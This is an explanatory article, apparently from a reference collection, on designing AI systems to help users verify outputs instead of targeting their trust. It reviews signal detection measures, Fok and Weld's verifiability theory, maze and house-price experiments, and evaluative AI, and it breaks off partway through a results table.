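# Supporting users' verification of AI work instead of targeting their trust

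## What is the difference between targeting trust and supporting verification?

Verification support is an approach to designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that aims to make people better at checking whether a particular piece of the system's work is correct. The more established approach targets people's trust, either to raise it or to match it to how reliable the system is. Both approaches address the same problem. AI systems now answer questions, summarise documents, write software and advise on medical and financial decisions. Much of that work is right but some is wrong, and somebody has to decide what to accept even though a wrong answer often looks just like a right one.

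### Trust, reliance and verification

Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers define trust in many ways. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". AI researchers still use this definition. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting an output. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because trust is only one influence on behaviour. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may still leave it switched off because starting it takes too long.

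Verification means finding out whether a particular output is correct, using evidence other than the system's own claims. For example, a user can verify a chatbot's figure by comparing it with a bank statement, but not by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

Suppose a woman prepares her tax return with an AI assistant that has served her well for three years and that she trusts. Before filing, she adds up the deductions and compares them with her receipts. She finds one receipt counted twice, corrects the total and files everything else as the assistant prepared it. Her trust is the attitude she started with, her reliance is filing the assistant's figures, and her verification is checking the deductions. Any of these can change without the others changing. On the night of the deadline, she might file without checking, even if she had little trust in the assistant, because she has no other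 way to finish. And she may trust the assistant as much as before after finding the mistake, since one slip in three years is roughly what she expected.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users behave like her. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, two-thirds of whom used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two ratings was .01 (95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). The respondents were mostly young students in technical subjects, and Pyae measured trust and checking with a single question each. When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −.12, which was still not statistically distinguishable from zero. People in this group who trust chatbots more may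 therefore check slightly less, but a strong tendency is unlikely. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reports that students often accepted the structure of a chatbot's answer while rejecting its specifics, and that they compared its answers with lecture notes and textbooks.

Users over-rely on a system when they accept wrong outputs and under-rely on it when they reject correct ones. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, and give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

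### What each objective measures

A trust target is a design goal stated as a level of user trust or reliance. Designers check whether they have met it with measures such as a questionnaire rating or the share of outputs the user accepts. Designers who aim to support verification instead measure the user's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

These scores can differ widely. In a made-up example, two reviewers each receive 100 outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time. Each accepts 90 and rejects 10, so both reviewers' acceptance rates match the system's accuracy. But one reviewer chooses which outputs to reject at random, while the other chooses by checking the work.

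| | Random reviewer (on average) | Checking reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 90 | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 9 | 2 |

The two reviewers do equally well against a target for the acceptance rate. But the error detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a user rejects, is 10% for the random reviewer and 80% for the other. A tenth of the work the random reviewer accepts is wrong, the same share as if nobody had reviewed it.

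Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with picking out signals from noise, gives this difference a standard form. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects and *F* the share of right outputs that the same person rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

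Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person separates wrong from right. The random reviewer has a *d′* of 0 and the checking reviewer a *d′* of about 2.9. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of a fault the person wants before rejecting anything. Verification support has to raise *d′*. A warning to be careful may only lower *c*, so that people reject more good work along with the bad.

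Researchers have begun to apply signal detection theory to AI use. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to model the checking tasks in a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to decision support and argues that an AI recommendation can shift an analyst's threshold for sufficient evidence, and that overall accuracy scores may hide this shift.

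Sensitivity is harder to measure than trust. A questionnaire can measure an attitude, but testing an ability requires outputs whose correctness is already known, often including deliberate mistakes. Asking people how well they check is no substitute because, as Peh and colleagues point out, self-report captures what people believe about their skill. They cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only 3 of which tested performance. Pyae's survey has the same limitation, since it shows that people say they check but doesn't show how many errors they catch.

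A change in design can also move trust and accuracy in opposite directions. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AI system's first-person hedging phrases lowered users' trust and raised their accuracy. A team told to maximise trust would have removed the hedges. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, when they watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, yet participants felt no need to check them. That counts as a gain on a measure of trust, but an unopened citation doesn't help users spot a false claim.

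### Why calibrated trust became the standard aim

Few researchers argue that users should trust a system regardless of what it can do. Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They call the goal calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

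They added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in reliability barely lowers trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The woman with the tax assistant shows functional specificity if she trusts its arithmetic more than its reading of handwritten receipts, and temporal specificity if she trusts it less in the weeks after a change in tax law.

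This aim caught on for good reasons. It applies to both the cruise ship and the paper mill, whereas encouraging more trust would help only in the mill. It also allows for the fact that no automation is perfectly reliable, and it could lead to complementary performance, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Most importantly, it suits situations where people can't check the machine's work. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand fully and something happens that its designers didn't foresee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* argues more generally that people need more information than they can gather and verify themselves, so without trust they would know very little.

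Calibrating users' trust remains a standard aim. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), developed at two American national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, rates an AI system on five dimensions, from performance to usability, so that users can adjust their trust. A high performance rating means that the developers know how well the system performs, which is useful even when it performs badly. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check news articles built on data, still lists trust calibration among the things an effective system must support.

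Calibration and verification therefore overlap more than a contrast between trust and checking suggests. Some of Lee and See's advice, such as showing a machine's intermediate results in a form operators can follow, helps people check as well as trust. Someone whose trust rose and fell with the correctness of each output would already be telling right outputs from wrong ones. In practice, though, much of what designers offer for calibration describes the system over many cases, such as its past accuracy and known weaknesses. Knowing that 90 answers in 100 are right doesn't help a user find the ten that are wrong. A confidence score on each answer helps more, but it comes from the system itself and isn't an independent check.

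Pyae also objects to this tradition's assumption that trust and verification are opposite ends of one scale, so that good calibration should make checking less necessary. The tax case suggests why this is doubtful. A well-calibrated user of a tool that is right 90% of the time still has good reason to check the items where a mistake would be expensive.

### Well-placed trust and the evidence for it

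The philosopher Onora O'Neill developed much of the argument for aiming at something other than trust while writing about hospitals, schools and banks. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) questioned the "crisis of trust" that British opinion polls seemed to show. People told pollsters they distrusted hospital consultants, yet complained when their operations were late. A single overall rating also hides the judgements that matter, since a person may sensibly trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack.

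In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), O'Neill calls it foolish to aim simply for more trust. More trust would not have helped the investors who lost billions of dollars in Bernie Madoff's fraud. The proper aim is well-placed trust and mistrust, which depend on whether the other party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Trust is an attitude of the party who gives it, while trustworthiness is a property of the party who receives it. According to O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, this is why no institution can obtain trust directly, though it can be trustworthy and supply evidence.

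O'Neill argues that publishing a lot of information is not enough if the people who need it cannot assess it. Her example is the medical consent form, which patients sign without being able to follow it. The signature protects the hospital from liability but gives the patient no useful information. In her view, institutions owe non-experts evidence they can understand and use to decide whether to trust. Gathering sources that merely repeat one another does not help either, just as buying a second copy of a newspaper does not make it more credible.

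Supporting verification shifts the designer's attention from the user's attitude to the material the user has to judge with. This shift applies fairly easily to software. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, Alglave (2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf. Alglave argues that because users grant trust, developers can only offer justifications for it, such as a person's ability to check an action, challenge it and have a mistake corrected.

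However, O'Neill thinks checking cannot fully replace trust. She holds that proofs and guarantees remove the need for trust where they exist, but that all guarantees are incomplete, so "at some point we just have to trust". When the woman checks her tax return against her bank statement, she needs to trust the assistant less and shifts some of her trust to the bank, which did not produce the answer.

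O'Neill's criticism of public-sector targets also illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. For example, hospitals told to shorten their waiting lists have reason to favour the procedures that shorten the lists fastest, even when other patients need treatment more.

### Four kinds of proposal and two hard questions

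Proposals for supporting verification fall into four families. Evaluative AI, proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller, gives evidence for and against each option a user is considering, without necessarily recommending one. Evidence-first presentation shows the source material before, beside or in place of the system's conclusion. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an example, a research assistant for development policy called AVA that cites sources down to the page. Contestable outputs come with grounds that a person can challenge and a defined process for changing the result if the challenge is sound. Certificates accompany an answer and make it much easier to check than to find. Examples include a marked path through a maze and a formal proof that a computer can check line by line.

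A verification score may be open to gaming, as a trust score is. A page layout or a photograph can raise a trust score without any change to the system. Similarly, a company that has to report how many errors its users catch has a reason to test them on errors that are easy to catch.

Checking can also take too much effort or be impossible. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists what it involves in everyday use: comparing claims with trusted sources, consulting several models, and asking local experts. Each takes time and effort, and the total grows with every answer. *Learning from AVA* warns that people are likely to skip verification when it demands too much of them. Some work is beyond a user's ability to check, however much effort they make. A patient cannot repeat a laboratory analysis, and a taxpayer who needs help with a complicated return may not be able to confirm every line.

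## When does an explanation let a person check an answer?

Designers who want people to catch an AI system's mistakes have usually started by making the system explain itself. The explanation may be a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction, a set of similar past cases, highlighted words or a written argument. Designers hope that people who see bad reasons will reject the answer based on them. Researchers often judge success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone.

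Whether a team gets there depends on *H* and *F*, the shares of wrong and right outputs that the person rejects. Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. A person who rejects an output solves the problem unaided and is right with probability *h*. The team's accuracy is then

*a*[(1 − *F*) + *Fh*] + (1 − *a*)*Hh*.

The first term covers the system's right outputs, which the person either accepts or rejects and then solves anyway. The second covers wrong outputs that the person catches and corrects. The total exceeds *a*, the system's accuracy on its own, only if

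*H*/*F* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h*/(1 − *h*)].

If the person and the system are equally accurate, the right-hand side is 1, and any ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is enough. If the system is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, the person has to reject wrong outputs at almost five times the rate of right ones. More accurate systems therefore require better checking, and most teams fall short. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, still calls complementary performance "elusive".

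### Fok and Weld's theory

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that these failures occur because an explanation improves joint decisions only as far as it lets the person verify that the answer is correct. An explanation that is clear, or that sets out the system's reasoning in full, doesn't improve the decision unless it also helps the person check the answer.

Their main example is a maze. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long search. Once a system has highlighted a path to an exit, anyone can trace it, and if the path never crosses a wall, the exit is right. The person doesn't need to know how the system found the path.

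Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems that computer scientists call NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, however long the certificate takes to find, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". An example is whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total. Nobody knows a method that answers every question of this kind quickly, but anyone who has the right selection can check it by adding up the numbers. The maze is only an analogy, since computers solve ordinary mazes easily, but for a person, a path through it is likewise harder to find than to check.

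A tool might predict that a defendant will commit another crime and list his age and earlier arrests as the factors that counted most. A judge can confirm his age, count the arrests and agree that both matter, but this doesn't show that he will reoffend, because other people of the same age with the same history do not. The outcome also depends on events that haven't happened yet, so no explanation could show whether the prediction is correct.

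Even in a maze, a highlighted path can show that a solution exists but not that there is none. If the path crosses a wall, the person learns that this path fails, but a legal path may still exist. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability.

Many explanations let a person verify an answer only partly. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of the path might be enough, because the person then has to find only the last stretch. But a small change to the question can make even a complete path nearly useless. Suppose the system has to say which of three exits is nearest, and draws a path to the one it chose. The person can confirm that the path is legal, but not that the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would bring complementary performance. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path is the shortest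 one to its exit.

The same type of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. A person can use highlighted text to check where Albert Einstein was born if the text comes from a trusted source and names Ulm as his birthplace. Highlighting is less useful for checking whether a film review is favourable. In Fok and Weld's example, a reviewer praises the special effects at the start but ends up disappointed, and the system wrongly classes the review as positive. Highlighting the praise would make that answer look reasonable. To find the mistake, a person has to read the whole review, which is the task the system was supposed to help with.

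Fok and Weld call this failure "plausible but wrong" and think it is common. They call a second failure "right for the wrong reason". For example, a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan might highlight a mark outside the lung. The doctor then has good reason to doubt the system, but the patient may still have cancer, so rejecting the diagnosis because of the bad explanation could mean rejecting a correct answer. To avoid that mistake, someone has to read the scan from scratch, and the explanation saves no time.

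Checking an answer also takes knowledge, even if only that walls block the way. Fok and Weld find a parallel in research on human groups. In 1980 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos set out conditions under which one member of a group can demonstrate a solution to the rest. One is that members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct answer. Laughlin and Alan Ellis later showed that, on mathematical problems and puzzles of this kind, a group needs only one member with the right answer.

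### Faithfulness and verifiability

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. Machine learning researchers test for faithfulness far more often than they test whether explanations help users. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading conferences. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% included a study with users.

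For a single decision, Fok and Weld think an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness to how the system reached its answer. A legal path through a maze is good evidence even if the system found it by luck. People also often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can be sound even though it doesn't describe how they got there. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a prediction.

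Moshkovitz and colleagues take the opposite view, that faithfulness is necessary in most cases. Much of the disagreement comes from the different uses they have in mind. An engineer looking for a fault in a model, or an auditor who suspects it uses a forbidden factor, needs to know what the model actually did. A loan officer deciding one application mainly needs to know whether the answer is right. But loan officers handle many applications, and Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can and can't do.

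### The 29 results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. For each, they asked whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance. Both answers were yes in 5 cases and no in 21. The other 3 cases were ambiguous, so no clear case contradicted the theory.

That close fit is open to doubt. Fok and Weld already knew how each experiment had turned out when they judged whether its explanations allowed checking. They also say verifiability is a matter of degree, so a skeptical reader could reclassify a few borderline cases and get a weaker pattern. The successes came from tasks such as puzzles and factual questions, which differ from predicting crime or judging a loan in many ways besides how easily people can check an answer. And most of the experiments predate chat models, so they provide little evidence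 about explanations written as fluent arguments.

A better test would keep the task the same and change only how hard the explanation is to check.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had already run such a test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and Fok and Weld drew on it. In five studies, 731 online participants had to pick the one of four exits that led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path that went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

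Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The differences below are coefficients from their statistical models, not percentage points. A positive number means less over-reliance in the second condition named, and an interval that includes zero means no clear difference.

| Conditions compared | Maze | Difference (95% credible interval) |
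|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, highlighted path | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Suggestion only, highlighted path | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion only, highlighted path | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written path, highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written path, highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents per maze | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

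The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes, where tracing a path is much less work than finding one. People could solve the easy mazes about as quickly as they could check the path.

The comparison with written paths is the best evidence for the theory. Some participants received directions in words, such as "left, up, right, up", which describe a path just as completely but take more effort to follow. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though the group was small and the study exploratory.

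In the last study, 76 participants could trade part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain.

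Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a visible flaw, and the participants had practised with feedback beforehand. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't supply such ideal explanations, and that their results may not carry over to high-stakes or uncertain decisions. The experiments show that many people will use an easy check when they have one, but not how often an AI system can provide one for tasks other than mazes.

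### Meta-analyses and a challenge to the theory

Later reviews agree that ordinary explanations seldom help. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. MIT Sloan, the business school behind the review, says the exceptions include tasks at which people outperform the AI. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note that about half of the pooled results involved an explanation, and that explanations brought no significant improvement.

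Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people across studies who saw only an AI prediction with people who also saw an explanation. The explanation raised performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The gain did not differ significantly between explanations that listed influential features, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the prediction. That agrees with Fok and Weld's point that the type of explanation doesn't determine whether it helps. But these three types rarely let anyone verify an answer, so the analysis can't show whether explanations that do would help more.

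Guo and colleagues dispute the theory itself. They ask how much an explanation could help an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities. A program typically computes the explanation, *Z*, from the features of the case, *X*, and the prediction, *Ŷ*. If the decision-maker can already see both, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*),

where *R* is the best expected score that anyone could reach with the information in brackets. The explanation adds nothing. It can help real people only because they miss things in the case that it may bring to their attention, and Guo and colleagues argue that this can happen without any verification. For example, a general warning that a system is unreliable verifies no particular answer, but it may lead a doctor to give more weight to their own examination of the patient.

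They support the argument by reanalysing two experiments from Fok and Weld's table. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were favourable, and none of the four types of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points.

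Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer, yet they raised accuracy, so Fok and Weld's claim is too strong if any gain in accuracy counts as an improvement. The participants were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, and they probably improved because highlights of any kind made them accept more advice from a system that was better at it. Accepting more advice in this way can raise a team's accuracy only to the system's own level, which people would also reach by accepting every answer. To beat a system that is at least as accurate as they are, people have to reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The equation is also compatible with the maze results. People need the highlighted path because searching takes effort, though an ideal reasoner wouldn't need it.

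### Explanations from chat models

A chat model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, which is Fok and Weld's "plausible but wrong" case. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations made people rely on an AI's predictions more without making them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. In fact-checking, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), highlighted words and similar examples do little to help people judge whether a claim is true, and can lead them to follow demonstrably wrong advice.

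The layout of an argument can make it easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to judge ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems and to name the faulty step in any they rejected. Students who saw the reasoning as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The diagram group was also about seven seconds faster per problem, but that difference was not statistically significant.

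These scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average. The rate at which students found the faulty step is better evidence, since rejecting a solution doesn't require knowing where the mistake is. That rate was 66.1% with text and 85.2% with the diagram. Zhou and colleagues had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so they can show that layout matters but not that the reasoning itself helped.

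Some mistakes are hard to find even when the reasoning is written out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and AI models on chains of reasoning that contained a contradiction, an invented fact or a missing premise. The missing premise was the hardest for both to detect. A reader can compare a contradiction with an earlier line and look up an invented fact, but there is no text to check when a premise is missing.

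## Do people decide better with evidence and no recommendation?

Most explanations justify an answer the system has already given. In evaluative AI, the person proposes the answer and the system responds with evidence.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what the person is thinking of doing and gives the points for and against it, then does the same for any alternative the person raises. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster. Yet Miller argues that most decision support works like Bluster. The audience's preference doesn't show which friend would lead them to better decisions.

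### Miller's argument

Miller draws on an account of abductive reasoning, the process of finding the best explanation for an observation. A doctor who sees an unusual mark on a patient's skin thinks of several conditions that could cause it, looks for signs that support or rule out each one, and settles on the most plausible. The doctor reopens the question if something new turns up. When a system recommends a diagnosis, the doctor also has to work out why the system chose it. Ordinary explanations help with that added question, but Miller wants the evidence to help the doctor work out what caused the mark.

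The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in expert decision-makers, who use intuition to narrow the field to a few options and then test these one at a time. Miller therefore wants to help people test their intuitions, whereas some designers want to suppress them. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

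The person also controls which options to examine. A conventional system that recommends a diagnosis of melanoma may explain why it didn't choose another condition, but it rarely gives the evidence for that condition, so a doctor who suspects it gets little help.

Miller sketches an interface for diagnosing skin lesions that lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for melanoma in the same way, and makes the final decision. But highlighting three diagnoses is still a kind of advice, and if the patient has one of the other four, the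 doctor may never look at the evidence for it.

Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. Recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. He also expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort, and he concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes they won't, because evaluative AI gives them more control and follows the way they already think.

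### Cognitive forcing

An earlier group of designs, called cognitive forcing, keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they can use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In the first, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The designs reduced over-reliance slightly compared with ordinary explanations, but overall performance didn't differ significantly, and participants liked these designs least.

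Gajos and Mamykina went further in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), showing people the explanation without any recommendation. People made better decisions and learned more. Miller regards all of these designs as Bluster because, even when the system hides its answer, the explanation covers only that answer, so a person who favours a different option learns nothing about it.

### How a system can weigh evidence

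To build an evaluative system, designers need a way to calculate how strongly each fact supports each option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

The top of the fraction is how often the fact occurs when the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference.

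Take a made-up house that may belong to the cheapest third of a local market. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Fact about the house | Share of cheap houses with it | Share of other houses with it | Weight for "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years old | 40% | 10% | +1.39 |
| Well built | 20% | 50% | −0.92 |
| Poor location | 30% | 20% | +0.41 |

If the three facts are independent among cheap houses and among the rest, their weights add up to about +0.88, which multiplies the odds that the house is cheap by 2.4. A third of all houses are cheap, so the odds start at 1 to 2 and rise to 1.2 to 1. That is a probability of about 55%, so a conventional system would recommend "cheap".

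Now suppose the buyer knows that the owners rebuilt the house last year. The house's age no longer means much, and leaving it out lowers the probability of "cheap" to 23%. The buyer can make that correction if they see the separate weights, but they can't tell from the recommendation alone how much it depended on the age. Le and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each weight by a factor for how important the person thinks the fact is. In their example, a model might give a lot of weight to dense hair in a photograph of skin, although a clinician should ignore it.

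A system that assumes its facts are independent may count much of the same evidence twice. For example, a house's age and the age of its wiring overlap as evidence, because old houses tend to have old wiring.

The weights also come from the model. A buyer can confirm that the house is 60 years old, but has to trust the system's estimate of how much age matters. So this evidence seldom lets anyone verify the answer by Fok and Weld's standard. It does let people apply what they know, and its value depends on whether they have information that the system lacks.

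### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online and asked each to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw the same six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw those weights but not the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, could view the weights for all three price bands but saw no prediction.

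| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score measures whether people are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The evaluative group took no longer than the other two groups and scored significantly better, although the effects were small. It also agreed with far fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than the group that saw the AI's predictions, but it disagreed with somewhat more of the right ones.

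Participants who never saw a prediction couldn't accept or reject it, so for them over-reliance means choosing the same wrong answer as the AI without knowing its answer. Someone working alone might also do that, and Le and colleagues had no group without AI help to show how often it happens. Over-reliance was about the same in both groups without a prediction, which suggests that hiding the prediction accounts for most of the drop. Showing evidence for all three bands seems to have mainly reduced under-reliance, which was 17 percentage points lower than among people who saw evidence for one unnamed band.

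Sensitivity, *d′*, gives a rough check on whether the evaluative group had only become more reluctant to agree with the AI. Calculated from the group averages, it is about 0.28 for the group shown the prediction, 0.12 for the group shown evidence for a hidden prediction, and 0.61 for the evaluative group, which was shown evidence for all three bands. The evaluative group was therefore better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but 0.61 is still low compared with about 2.9 for the checking reviewer in the earlier made-up example.

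The evaluative group's better Brier scores may come partly from lower confidence rather than from choosing the right price more often. Le and colleagues calculated the scores from how confident a person was in an answer and whether it was right. Someone who put 50% on every answer would have scored 0.25 however often they were right, and all three groups averaged worse than that, so being less confident could have improved a group's score.

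The choice of houses also favoured designs that make people follow the AI less. Le and colleagues deliberately picked six houses that the model got right and six that it got wrong. Real systems are usually right more often. If *a* is the system's accuracy and the rates in the table stay the same, the evaluative design produces more correct answers than a visible prediction only when

*a*/(1 − *a*) < 20.6*q*/6.6,

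where 20.6 is the reduction in over-reliance in percentage points, 6.6 is the increase in under-reliance, and *q* is the share of caught errors that people go on to correct. If they correct every one, the design helps as long as the system is right less than about 76% of the time. If they correct half, the limit is about 61%. People might behave differently with a more accurate system, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how much the result depends on a model that was wrong half the time.

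In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices in writing. People who saw evidence for all three bands referred to it more often than the other groups. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction relied mostly on the facts about the house, probably because the weights were hard to interpret without knowing which price they supported.

The written answers also show how people handled conflicting evidence. For one house, the weights were mixed for both "low" and "medium". Participants noticed the uncertainty, and some chose "medium" because the house's age counted strongly against "low". For another house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone in the evaluative group chose "medium", but the true price was high.

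Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. The system didn't recommend a single answer for people to resist, but they still followed its evidence to a wrong answer. The same weakness would let a developer steer users by choosing which evidence to show.

Miller had expected the evaluative design to make people feel more in control and work harder. In the first experiment, the evaluative group didn't differ significantly from the recommendation group in how much control they felt, how difficult they found the task or how much they trusted the system. But each person saw only one design, so nobody could compare them.

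### An experiment that found no benefit

Kornowicz (2024) reached a less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. The experiment had 375 participants in Germany, who each saw 20 facts about four real people, such as their age, education and working hours. Participants estimated the probability that each person's income was above the national median. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates, on top of a £3 fee. Kornowicz set the bonus high to imitate a decision with larger stakes.

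The AI was a simple statistical model that was right in 15 of the 20 cases from which the four were drawn. Its evidence came from SHAP, a method that calculates how much each fact contributed to a prediction. In a pilot test, people didn't understand bar charts of these contributions well, so Kornowicz added a text version written by a language model. In the evaluative group, participants had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

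| Group | Participants | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, shown at once | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

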